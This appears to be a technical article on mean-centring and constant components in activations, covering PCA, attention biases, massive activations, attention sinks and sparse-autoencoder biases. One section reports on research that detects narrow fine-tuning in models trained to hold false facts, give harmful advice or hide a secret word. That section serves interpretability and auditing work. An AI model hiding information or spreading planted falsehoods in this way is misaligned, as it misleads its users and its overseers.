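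The negative coefficient applies to a brand with a quality rating of zero. Echambadi and Hess consider it sensible that such a brand would hurt the new product. But respondents rated quality on a seven-point scale, which normally starts at 1, so probably no brand could have received a zero.

Iacobucci and Schneider (2017), in *Mean centering, multicollinearity, and moderators in multiple regression*, defend centring because it can clarify the coefficients and does not change R². This is compatible with the proof, and Echambadi and Hess also accept centring as an aid to interpretation, though they call the centred reading different rather than better. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (2025) reports that textbook advice still ranges from calling centring mandatory to calling it more trouble than it is worth. It also argues against calling a centred coefficient a "main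 effect", because x1 has a different slope at every value of x2. Echambadi and Hess use the term for the average slope over the data, which the centred coefficient does equal, but a reader could easily mistake it for a slope that holds at every value of x2.

Centring can also hide a real problem. Suppose one coordinate of an activation always lies between 99.9 and 100.1. Its column is almost exactly 100 times the column of ones, so its weight is hard to estimate separately from the intercept when the data are noisy. After centring, the column of ones is gone and the coordinate looks like an ordinary variable with a small spread. Velilla (2018), in *A Note on Collinearity Diagnostics and Centering*, notes that centring may fail to reveal why a regression is unstable, and Echambadi and Hess recommend checking for such problems on uncentred data. The same advice applies to an analyst looking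 for constant directions, because centring subtracts the constant component.

Products occur inside transformers too, since an attention score multiplies a query by a key. Take a unit that computes x1·x2 on the example's inputs. In centred coordinates it computes

(u1 + 4)(u2 + 1) = u1·u2 + u1 + 4·u2 + 4.

The original formula is a pure interaction, while the centred one has a separate effect for each input. In the centred formula, u2 alone accounts for 16/18 of the output's variance. An analyst who says that a query and a key "contribute separately" to a score should therefore state the origin from which they are measured.

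For a product, either set of coefficients determines the other, but this is not true for a ReLU. The example unit has slopes (2, 1) around the mean input and (0, 0) around the zero input, where it is off, so its behaviour near zero does not determine its behaviour near the data.

### Principal components with and without the mean

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data with a few new variables. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define these variables as uncorrelated, with each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. Their directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Some analysts do not centre the data and use the average of xxᵀ instead of C. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, gives this uncentred matrix as C + μμᵀ, where μ is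 the data mean.

For the example's inputs,

```
| 17  4 |     | 1  0 |     | 16  4 |
|  4  2 |  =  | 0  1 |  +  |  4  1 |
```

The uncentred matrix has eigenvalues 18 and 1, and its leading eigenvector points along the mean, (4, 1). An analyst who reported that one component explains 18/19, or 95%, of the data would mostly be describing the mean, which contributes 17 of the 18. After centring, both eigenvalues are 1, so all directions have equal variance.

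*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) examines the folklore that the first principal component of uncentred data captures the mean, so one can discard it and keep the rest. The paper shows that the first component approaches the mean's direction when the mean is large enough relative to the difference between the largest and smallest variances. In the example that difference is zero, so any nonzero mean would set the first component's direction.

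Discarding the first component can still be a mistake, because it removes the variation along the mean as well as the mean itself. In the example, it would remove half of the variance. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes the favourable case, in which centring removes the first component and every other component moves up one place. This requires the data to vary little along the mean.

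The other components can also point the wrong way. Suppose x2 varies by 3 around its mean instead of by 1. The inputs then vary most along the x2 axis, and centred PCA finds that axis. In uncentred PCA, the extra variation pulls the first direction away from the mean, from 14 degrees to about 24 degrees off the x1 axis. The second direction must be at right angles to the first, so it is also about 24 degrees off the x2 axis.

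How much the two methods differ in practice depends on the data. Cadima and Jolliffe's *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) concludes from its bounds and examples that their results have more in common than one might suppose. Honeine also lists reasons to leave data uncentred, one of which is that many kinds of data are never negative and centring removes this property. This applies to activations after a ReLU, where zero means that a unit is off. After centring, an inactive unit has a negative value that depends on its activity on other inputs.

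Interpretability researchers often centre their data before applying PCA, though not always on the dataset mean. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, computed one vector for each of several hundred roles and subtracted the average over roles before applying PCA. The resulting components describe how the roles differ. They cannot show what all the roles share, because that was subtracted with the average.

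Centring doesn't always remove a dominant direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports centred PCA on 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In layers 3 to 6, one direction still accounted for 92 to 93% of the variance, compared with about 4 to 5% in untrained copies of the model. A few tokens with extreme values could produce this result, but a nearly constant direction could not, because it would have almost no variance. If a share p of the tokens has the same large value along a direction and the rest have zero, subtracting the mean removes only a share p of the sum of squares along it. When p is 1%, 99% remains after centring.

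### When a difference in means reflects a difference in the factor

Psychologists who compare groups of people need to know what a difference in average scores means. Factor analysis models the answers to several test items as

x = τ + Λη + ε,

where η is a hidden quantity called a *factor*, such as arithmetic ability. The *loadings* Λ give the effect of the factor on each item, the *item intercepts* τ give the expected scores when the factor is zero, and ε is noise. Ordinary factor analysis uses only covariances, which contain no trace of τ. Adding the average scores gives the model a *mean structure*: the average of x is τ + Λκ, where κ is the average of the factor.

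Adding a constant c to everyone's factor value and subtracting Λc from the intercepts has no measurable effect. Activations and biases can be traded off in the same way. To remove this ambiguity, psychologists usually set the factor's mean to zero in one group and estimate the other group's mean relative to it.

The estimate is meaningful only if the items work the same way in both groups. William Meredith set out the conditions for this in 1993. The one that matters for averages, now generally called *scalar invariance*, requires the loadings and intercepts to be the same in both groups. The intercepts then cancel, and the difference between the groups' average item scores is Λ times the difference between their factor averages.

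Suppose three items have loadings 1, 2 and 1, and the second group's average ability is higher by 1. Under scalar invariance, its average scores are higher by 1, 2 and 1. If the second group's version of the third item also contains a hint worth 2 points, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. Dividing the total difference by the total loading would then give an ability difference of 1.5 instead of 1. The hint can be detected here because the differences are not proportional to the loadings, but hints worth 1, 2 and 1 points on the three items would be indistinguishable from higher average ability.

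Interpretability researchers make the same comparison when they subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. The coordinates of the activation correspond to the items, and the concept they are looking for corresponds to the factor. If one set of prompts is also longer or formatted differently, the difference can include a shift unrelated to the concept. Matching the prompts in every other respect is the practical counterpart of scalar invariance.

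A language model may have no common intercept to hold fixed. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides Gemma-2-2B's activations into regions, each with its own mean and loadings. The means tended to correspond to broad themes and the loadings to narrower ones. For example, one region's mean promoted words about sleep, while its loadings separated sleep disorders from waking up. A region's mean is constant within that region, but subtracting it would remove the theme.

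The factor model is also linear. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one group of inputs, and −3 or 3 in another. Both averages are zero. After ReLU the averages are 0.5 and 1.5, and they differ only because the groups had different spreads. A difference in mean activation after a nonlinearity therefore does not by itself show that any mean differed before it.

### The DC atom in image dictionaries

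In *dictionary learning*, an algorithm learns a long list of patterns, called atoms, and represents each small patch of an image as a sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders do much the same with activations. In the image experiments for K-SVD, an algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, one atom has the same value at every pixel and never changes during training. The pixel values of every other atom average zero. Engineers call the constant atom the DC atom, after direct current. It accounts for a patch's overall brightness, so the other atoms can describe edges and textures.

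The DC atom is usually active, but it is not a constant feature because its strength varies with the brightness of the patch. That strength is proportional to the average over one patch's pixels, so it corresponds to the average that LayerNorm subtracts rather than the dataset mean. In the example, the dataset mean has a component of 3.54 along the all-ones direction and 2.12 perpendicular to it, so removing the all-ones component still leaves a non-zero mean in the remaining coordinate.

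The all-ones atom suits images because patches from random places in photographs have about the same average brightness at every pixel, so their dataset mean points in nearly the same direction as the all-ones vector. In the language models that Gupta and colleagues measured, however, most activations were nearly orthogonal to that vector. An all-ones atom would therefore capture little in those models, and the dataset mean would be a better direction for a reserved atom.

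Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*, built the early layers of an image classifier without gradient descent, using one DC direction and the principal components of what remained. They gave every unit in a layer the same bias, large enough that the input to ReLU was never negative. ReLU therefore changed nothing, and the bias affected only the DC direction of the next layer, where it was easy to track.

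This keeps the constant separate from the content through several layers, but only because the design prevents ReLU from changing any values. In an ordinary trained network, ReLU does change values, so the effect of the biases varies with the input and a single reserved direction cannot represent it.

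## Constant directions in trained language models

Kuo and colleagues designed their network to keep the constant in one known direction. Developers do not design language models this way. Some of a language model's constants come from bias parameters, and others arise during training, even in models without bias parameters.

### Biases inside attention

An attention module consists of several heads. For each token, a head computes a query from that token's activation, and a key and a value from the activation of every token it can attend to. It scores each key by its dot product with the query. Softmax turns the scores into weights a1, a2, … that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) worked out what a bias does in each of the query, key and value projections.

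If token j has activation hj and value Wv·hj + bv, the head's output is

Σ aj(Wv·hj + bv) = Σ aj·Wv·hj + bv,

because the weights sum to 1. The value bias reaches the output in full, whichever tokens the head attends to. An analyst can therefore take it out of the head, multiply it by the module's output matrix and add the result to the module's output bias, without changing the model.

A key bias cancels in the softmax, as noted earlier for GPT-2. A query bias bq adds bq·Wk·hj to the score of token j. This amount depends on token j but not on the token the query came from, so it gives the head a fixed preference for some tokens over others.

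To check this, Namazifar and colleagues replaced the biases in a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% with random key biases, but fell to 70.1% with random query biases and to 49.1%, roughly chance, with random value biases. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch without key biases, and its test loss was 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 when key biases were included. They conclude that the value bias matters more than the query bias. However, the random numbers may be much larger than the trained biases, in which case the test measures how much a large disturbance reduces accuracy rather than how much the trained biases contribute.

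The key bias does not cancel in models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama and gpt-oss. These models rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position before taking the dot product. The rotation applies to the bias as well, so the amount it adds to a score depends on the distance between the two tokens, and softmax only cancels amounts that are the same for every token. Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, the rotation is 90 degrees per position, and the query and the key bias are both (1, 0) before rotation. The bias then adds 1 to the score of the token itself, 0 to that of the previous token and −1 to that of the one before.

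This may be why some developers kept the biases. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says the team removed biases from most layers but added them to the query, key and value projections to help the model extrapolate. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, noticed attention biases in gpt-oss and pointed to a proof by Namazifar and colleagues that the key bias is redundant. That proof does not cover rotary embeddings, so it doesn't apply to gpt-oss, which uses them.

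The value bias needs the attention weights to sum to 1, and in gpt-oss they don't. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. This number works like the score of an extra key that has no value attached, and is known as a learned sink. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the sink's share of the weight without scaling up the rest. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this amounts to multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by

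g = sigmoid(log Σ exp(sj) − s0),

where sj is the score of token j and s0 is the learned number. The weights sum to g, which is always below 1, and the value bias contributes g·bv instead of bv.

For example, if a head scores two tokens at 0 and its sink is also 0, each gets a third of the weight, and two thirds of the value bias reaches the output. If a key bias adds 2 to both tokens' scores, the share of the value bias that reaches the output rises to 94%. The key bias changes the output even though it adds the same amount to both tokens. Both biases are fixed parameters, but what they add to the output depends on the input. Moving the value bias of gpt-oss into the output bias would therefore change the model.

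### Which models keep bias parameters

GPT-2 has biases throughout, while Llama normally has none in its attention, MLP or normalisation layers. Qwen models up to Qwen2.5 have query, key and value biases. In Qwen2.5, *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* finds that the key bias dominates the length of the keys, so two keys can have a high cosine similarity mostly because they share the bias.

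The gpt-oss models have query, key and value biases. They also have biases in the router, the part that chooses which of several MLPs process a token, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that adopts the learned sink from gpt-oss. *The novelty exposed* reproduces the reference code for Llama and Qwen3, in which attention biases are a configuration switch. An analyst therefore needs to check the configuration of the particular model, not just its family.

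Biases near the output can be the easiest to interpret. GPT-2 and BERT have a final LayerNorm whose learned shift comes just before the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each word. Multiplying the shift by that matrix gives a fixed amount for each word, which the model adds to that word's score in every context. Kobayashi and colleagues found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) that the shift makes common words more likely and rare words less likely. Shrinking the shift by a suitable amount made generated text more diverse while keeping it fluent.

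Without any information about the context, a language model's best guess is to predict words according to their frequency, much like the average answer that the networks studied by Rubruck and colleagues learned first. A model with RMSNorm lacks the learned bias that LayerNorm uses to shift predictions toward frequent words, so it has to represent word frequency some other way.

### Massive activations

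*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported large constants in models without bias parameters. The researchers looked for single coordinates whose absolute value was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In a short prompt, LLaMA2-7B had at most four of these "massive activations" among about 40,000 numbers. They were in two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude at that layer was about 0.2. The massive activations appeared after layer 2 and hardly changed until layer 30.

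The researchers then overwrote these few numbers in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
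| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized coordinates to zero did no harm. The models evidently depend on the massive activations but make almost no use of the small differences in their values between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe them as fixed biases. This description holds only at the tokens where they occur, since the experiment put the mean back only there.

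Later layers attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations. The researchers split an attention head's output into the part that comes from those tokens and the part that comes from all others. In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was nearly the same for every token in the text, and similar across texts. It therefore acted as a value bias, even though the attention modules have no parameter for one.

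If massive activations stand in for a missing bias parameter, a model that has such a parameter shouldn't develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had one extra learned key k′ and one extra learned value v′, available to every token. The model performed as well as standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. A bias added to all existing keys would cancel in the softmax, but k′ doesn't cancel because it is a separate key that takes attention away from the other tokens.

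Sun, Chen and colleagues found constants in image models as well. Some vision transformers have "registers", extra tokens that their designers thought would collect information about the whole image. The researchers replaced every register's activation at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, stayed at 87.0%, and the accuracy of three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On this test, at least, accuracy did not depend on the registers carrying any information about the image.

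### How a model without biases makes a constant

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early components, usually MLPs, write the huge values into the residual stream. Near the end of the network, one or a few components cancel these values by writing others of similar size and opposite sign. The components in between add hundreds or thousands of times less to those coordinates, so the values stay nearly constant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer and keep a stable direction afterward. Their trigger is less settled, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier the same year holds for only a few models.

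Normalisation then makes the activations of these tokens almost identical. In the earlier example, dividing by the root mean square made a constant vary between inputs. Here it removes most of the variation, because a few huge coordinates dominate the root mean square. For example, RMSNorm turns the made-up activations (2000, −1200, 1, 2) and (2200, −1320, −2, 1) both into (1.71, −1.03, 0.00, 0.00) to two decimal places. The first two coordinates keep their ratio, and the differences between the tokens shrink to almost nothing. The next layer multiplies this vector by its key and value matrices, which gives nearly the same key and value on every input, without a bias parameter for either.

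GPT-2 does have biases, and they serve a similar purpose. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), the model attends heavily to the first token because of the combined effect of the learned query bias, the first MLP's transformation of the position signal, and the key projection.

### Attention sinks as switches

An *attention sink* is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Later experiments support the view that sinks make up for something missing from the attention module, but suggest that the missing part is not a constant vector in the output.

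*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested the extra key and the extra value separately. In models with an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, the sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and massive activations did not appear. Extra learned values without extra keys had no effect on the sink. All these models performed about equally well. The models therefore needed a place to put attention that would have little effect on the output, rather than a constant added to the output. The first token normally provides such a place because its value vector is short.

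Softmax attention heads need a sink because their weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute on a given token must still attend to something. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink on a task where the model should respond only when a trigger appears. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink.

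Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several possible causes by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models with one change at a time. The sink ratio in this selection of their results measures how common sinks are across heads:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each component | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
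| Gate on each channel, set by the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each channel, with fixed learned values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra normalisation sharply reduced the massive activations but left the sinks in place, while training only on late positions did the reverse. Massive activations are therefore only one way a model can form sinks. A gate that depends on the current activation removed nearly all the sinks, whereas a gate with fixed values hardly reduced them. This suggests that sinks do more than supply a constant, since a fixed parameter should have been a better substitute for that.

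Attention sinks look more like switches than like the fixed bias on the attention output that the 2024 account described. The sink's value vector is nearly constant, but the weight on it can change from token to token. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink leaves 10% for the rest of the text, which largely turns the head off. Subtracting a head's average output removes the sink's average contribution but not the variation in how far the head is switched on, and that variation can be informative about the input.

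The design used in gpt-oss, a learned number with no value vector attached, has had mixed results as a replacement. *Softpick* (2025) reports a largest coordinate of about 1,800 in a model with this kind of sink, compared with 136 in one with gated attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the design and left it out, reporting that the first token was still a sink in several heads and that perplexity did not improve consistently. But the MiMo-V2-Flash team saw large gains from it in a model where many layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens.

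The extra keys in the 2024 experiments replaced the first token as a sink much more completely than the number in gpt-oss did. This may be because the keys' scores depend on the query, while the number in gpt-oss is the same for every query. However, the models also differ in size and training, and none of these papers tests the explanation directly. Architecture is also not the only influence, since *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports removing almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective.

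### Means that depend on position

The dataset mean is one vector for all tokens, but the first token of a text has a very different average activation from the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position and checked whether it developed massive activations. In each of the seven models, more than 98% of tokens did, though the same tokens rarely did later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention module applies the same linear map to it in every text. These maps move almost any first token towards the direction that triggers the massive activations.

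Subtracting a global mean barely changes a value that is large on only a few tokens, and it shifts all the other tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 2,557 on the first token of each text and averages zero on the rest. In texts of 4,096 tokens, its overall mean is about 0.6. Subtracting this mean leaves the first token at over 2,556 and shifts the others by −0.6, three times the median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B. In texts of 64 tokens, the mean would be about 40, so the result also depends on text length.

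Other positions can have their own means too. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so part of each activation depends only on the token's position. In the running example, suppose that (3, 0) and (3, 2) occur at one position and (5, 0) and (5, 2) at another. Subtracting the global mean, (4, 1), leaves a difference of 2 between the positions along x1, which an analyst could mistake for a difference in content. Subtracting each position's own mean, (3, 1) or (5, 1), leaves only the variation in x2.

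Subtracting a separate mean at each position removes everything that is fixed within a position, just as the separate constants in Greene's regression remove everything that is fixed within a family. This makes it the wrong method for studying how the model keeps track of position. It also misses some sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first full stop also has massive activations, but its position varies from text to text. A reasonable minimum is to leave the first token out when computing a mean, then check for other tokens with extreme values before trusting the result.

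### Constants that carry information about training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can shift a model's average activation in a way that reveals what the dataset was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven existing ones with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one preferred cats after training on number sequences.

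The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one middle-layer activation from the other and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five positions. They then interpreted the resulting vectors in two main ways:

- They inserted a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens it predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data at the most informative position. For the model that preferred cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".
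- They added a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. The answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about "cat coffee".

To measure how much these results reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. When it could also ask the models up to five questions, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second. An agent that had the activation results but asked no questions identified the broad purpose in 82% of cases.

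Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the shift. If all the training examples share a topic, a model can lower its loss by representing that topic regardless of the current text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three base models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text got better in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting explanation implies. In Gemma they got slightly worse, but similar replacements along other directions also made them worse, so the Gemma result is unclear.

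The explanation also implies that making the training data less uniform should weaken the shift. Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened it greatly. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. However, mixing in ordinary text also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably in Llama. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be unusually easy to interpret with the methods that researchers test on them.

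The measurements are averages over many texts, so they show that the mean shift is informative and affects predictions, but not that every text shifts by the same amount. An analyst who centres activations by subtracting each model's own mean at each position before comparing the two models would remove exactly the vector that Minder and colleagues interpreted. To keep that vector, the analyst could subtract the original model's mean from both.

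An analyst can delete GPT-2's key biases without losing anything, but LLaMA2 works only if its massive activations stay near their usual values. A constant shift left by fine-tuning may carry information about the fine-tuning, so it is worth interpreting before subtracting. The size of a constant alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it is removable, necessary or informative.

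## Sparse autoencoders: decoder bias, prior centring and dense latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that applies dictionary learning to a model's activations, reconstructing each activation from a few learned directions. Language model activations also contain constant components, which the analyst can subtract before training. Otherwise, the SAE has to represent them with a bias or with its learned features.

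### What the two biases do

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each entry of z is the strength, normally zero or positive, of one *latent*, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses this form. Training reduces the squared error between x and its reconstruction x̂ while keeping most latents at zero. A ReLU SAE keeps them at zero by adding an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the strengths, to the loss. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold and sets its strength to zero when it falls below that threshold.

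The encoder bias e determines how often each latent is on. If the weighted sum reaching a ReLU latent follows a bell curve centred on zero, the latent is on for half of all inputs. A bias of minus two standard deviations reduces this to about 2%. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) argues more generally that a latent whose weighted sum averages zero can be sparse only if most inputs fall below its threshold, so the encoder needs a bias. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) reports that regularised training tends to make these biases negative. It argues that negative biases help learning but harm the encoding, because each latent then responds only to a small region of inputs and several latents cannot jointly describe a larger one.

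In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) describe the decoder bias b as the reconstruction when every latent is zero. This reconstruction usually differs from the average activation.

### The best decoder bias

Suppose the latents and their directions are fixed, and only b can change. The average squared error is lowest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, which means that the leftover x − Dz − b must average zero. Therefore

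b = μ − Dz̄,

where μ is the dataset mean and z̄ contains the average strength of each latent. The best bias is the mean activation minus the average of what the latents rebuild, which has the same form as the formula for a regression intercept.

The bias equals the dataset mean only if Dz̄ = 0. A latent that is never negative and sometimes on has a positive average, so the latents' average contributions must cancel, for example because they come in opposite pairs. The running example has inputs (3, 0), (3, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2), and the following SAEs all rebuild them exactly:

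| Decoder bias | Latents | Average number on | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x1 and x2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | x1 − 3 and x2 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 1), the mean | Distance right, left, up and down from the mean | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 1), the mean | One diagonal direction for each input | 1 | 1.41 |

With a bias of (3, 0), each latent has an average strength of 1, and the formula gives (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0). This bias is a corner of the data rather than its centre. Since all four SAEs have zero error, only the sparsity rule can distinguish them.

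Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses the best bias to simplify the whole training problem. Putting μ − Dz̄ in place of b turns the error into

(x − μ) − D(z − z̄),

so the reconstruction depends only on centred activations and centred latents. The penalty still applies to the uncentred strengths. Adding the same vector to every activation therefore changes the best bias but not the best latents. Dorrell derives this for latents that the analyst can choose freely, and notes that the argument also holds with a standard ReLU encoder, whose own bias can absorb the shift. If training always found the best solution, subtracting the mean beforehand would make no difference.

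Dorrell also works out that, under an L1 penalty, b ends up at the *geometric median* when latents are plentiful and the reconstruction is nearly perfect. This is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In the example it happens to be the mean, (4, 1), which is why the last SAE has the lowest sum of strengths. For a sparse feature, the median and mean are far apart. If activations along some direction are 0 on 70% of tokens and 10 on the rest, the mean is 3 and the median is 0. With a bias of 0, the SAE needs only one latent, with an average strength of 3, but with a bias of 3 it needs one latent for each side of the bias, with a combined average strength of 4.2.

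### What a constant costs

No common sparsity rule counts a constant stored in the decoder bias b. If the same constant is stored as a latent, the L1 penalty applies to it in full on every token. In the example, the mean has a length of 4.12, so listing it as a latent would add more than twice as much to the penalty as the latents x1 − 3 and x2 together. Dorrell's analysis rules out such a latent at the optimum. If a latent's strength never falls to zero, subtracting its lowest value from every strength and adding the corresponding vector to b lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

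TopK does not penalise a latent's strength, but a latent that is always on takes one of the k places on every token. That is under 2% of the places when k = 64 and an eighth when k = 8. Some penalties depend on strength only up to a point. The set-up in the January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* penalises each latent by the hyperbolic tangent of four times its strength, which levels off quickly. A constant latent of strength 100 therefore gets almost exactly the same penalty as one of strength 1, though both are penalised on every token.

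An SAE without a decoder bias can only reconstruct the mean of its inputs through its latents, which are subject to the sparsity penalty. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) trains such an SAE, with an L1 penalty, on the queries of attention heads, which contain a constant vector in any model with query biases. The method also penalises large encoder biases, which discourages high activation thresholds.

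### Tied biases, separate biases and prior centring

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, subtracted the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + e), x̂ = Dz + b.

This is the *tied* or *pre-encoder* bias. It doesn't let an SAE express anything new, because an encoder bias of e − Eb has the same effect, but it changes how gradient descent trains the SAE.

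The tied bias had an unexpected side effect in wide SAEs. Many latents almost never fired, and their encoder weights all pointed in nearly the same direction. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains that some of the transformer's neurons were weakly active over the whole dataset. Because b is generally not the mean, subtracting it left a consistent non-zero value on each of these neurons. Encoder weights of the opposite sign to b turned these values into an extra negative bias.

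By the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team had dropped the subtraction and started both biases at zero. Fewer than 1% of latents were *dead*, meaning they did not fire in 10 million samples. But the team made several changes at once to lower the training loss and did not test each one separately, so the improvement is not evidence for separate biases. The team thought the most important change was to stop fixing the length of the decoder's columns.

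In January 2025, Anthropic still started the decoder bias b at zero but chose the encoder bias e from the data, so that each of the m latents initially fired on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs. The team considered this important for avoiding dead latents. It also indirectly corrects for the mean input μ, which adds a constant w·μ to the pre-activation of a latent with encoder weights w. Choosing the latent's bias to give a certain firing rate cancels that constant.

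Other researchers remove the mean before training:

- Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracts the mean of the training activations so that the latents describe variation rather than a shared offset.
- Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, study networks that solve physics equations. They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and leave out the pre-encoder bias because the subtraction already does its job.
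- Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues standardise activations in the same way, using only the training data to compute the mean.

All three rightly keep a decoder bias, because the best b after centring is −Dz̄, which is zero only if the latents' average contributions cancel. In the example, the SAE with latents x1 − 3 and x2 would need a bias of (−1, −1) on centred data. Centring also doesn't prevent every dead latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues still had 286 dead latents in their full-scale run until they added an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents on the remaining error.

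The SAE in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) subtracts a learned vector from each activation, then normalises the activation by subtracting its coordinate average and dividing by its length. The decoder reconstructs this normalised activation rather than the original, so the learned vector changes the target as well as the input. A very large vector would make all targets nearly identical and therefore easy to reconstruct, unless the training procedure prevents it.

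### What happens when the bias starts at zero

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) compared SAEs whose tied bias was initialised at zero with SAEs whose tied bias was initialised at the centre of the activations. They found that this choice can determine which latents ever become useful.

In the running example, the four inputs all lie within a 34-degree wedge. A latent with random encoder weights and no bias yet therefore has a 41% chance of giving a negative weighted sum on all four. It is then dead and gets no training signal from the reconstruction error. It has another 41% chance of being on for all four inputs, and only a 19% chance of distinguishing between them. After centring, the inputs surround the origin, so every latent is on for some inputs and off for others.

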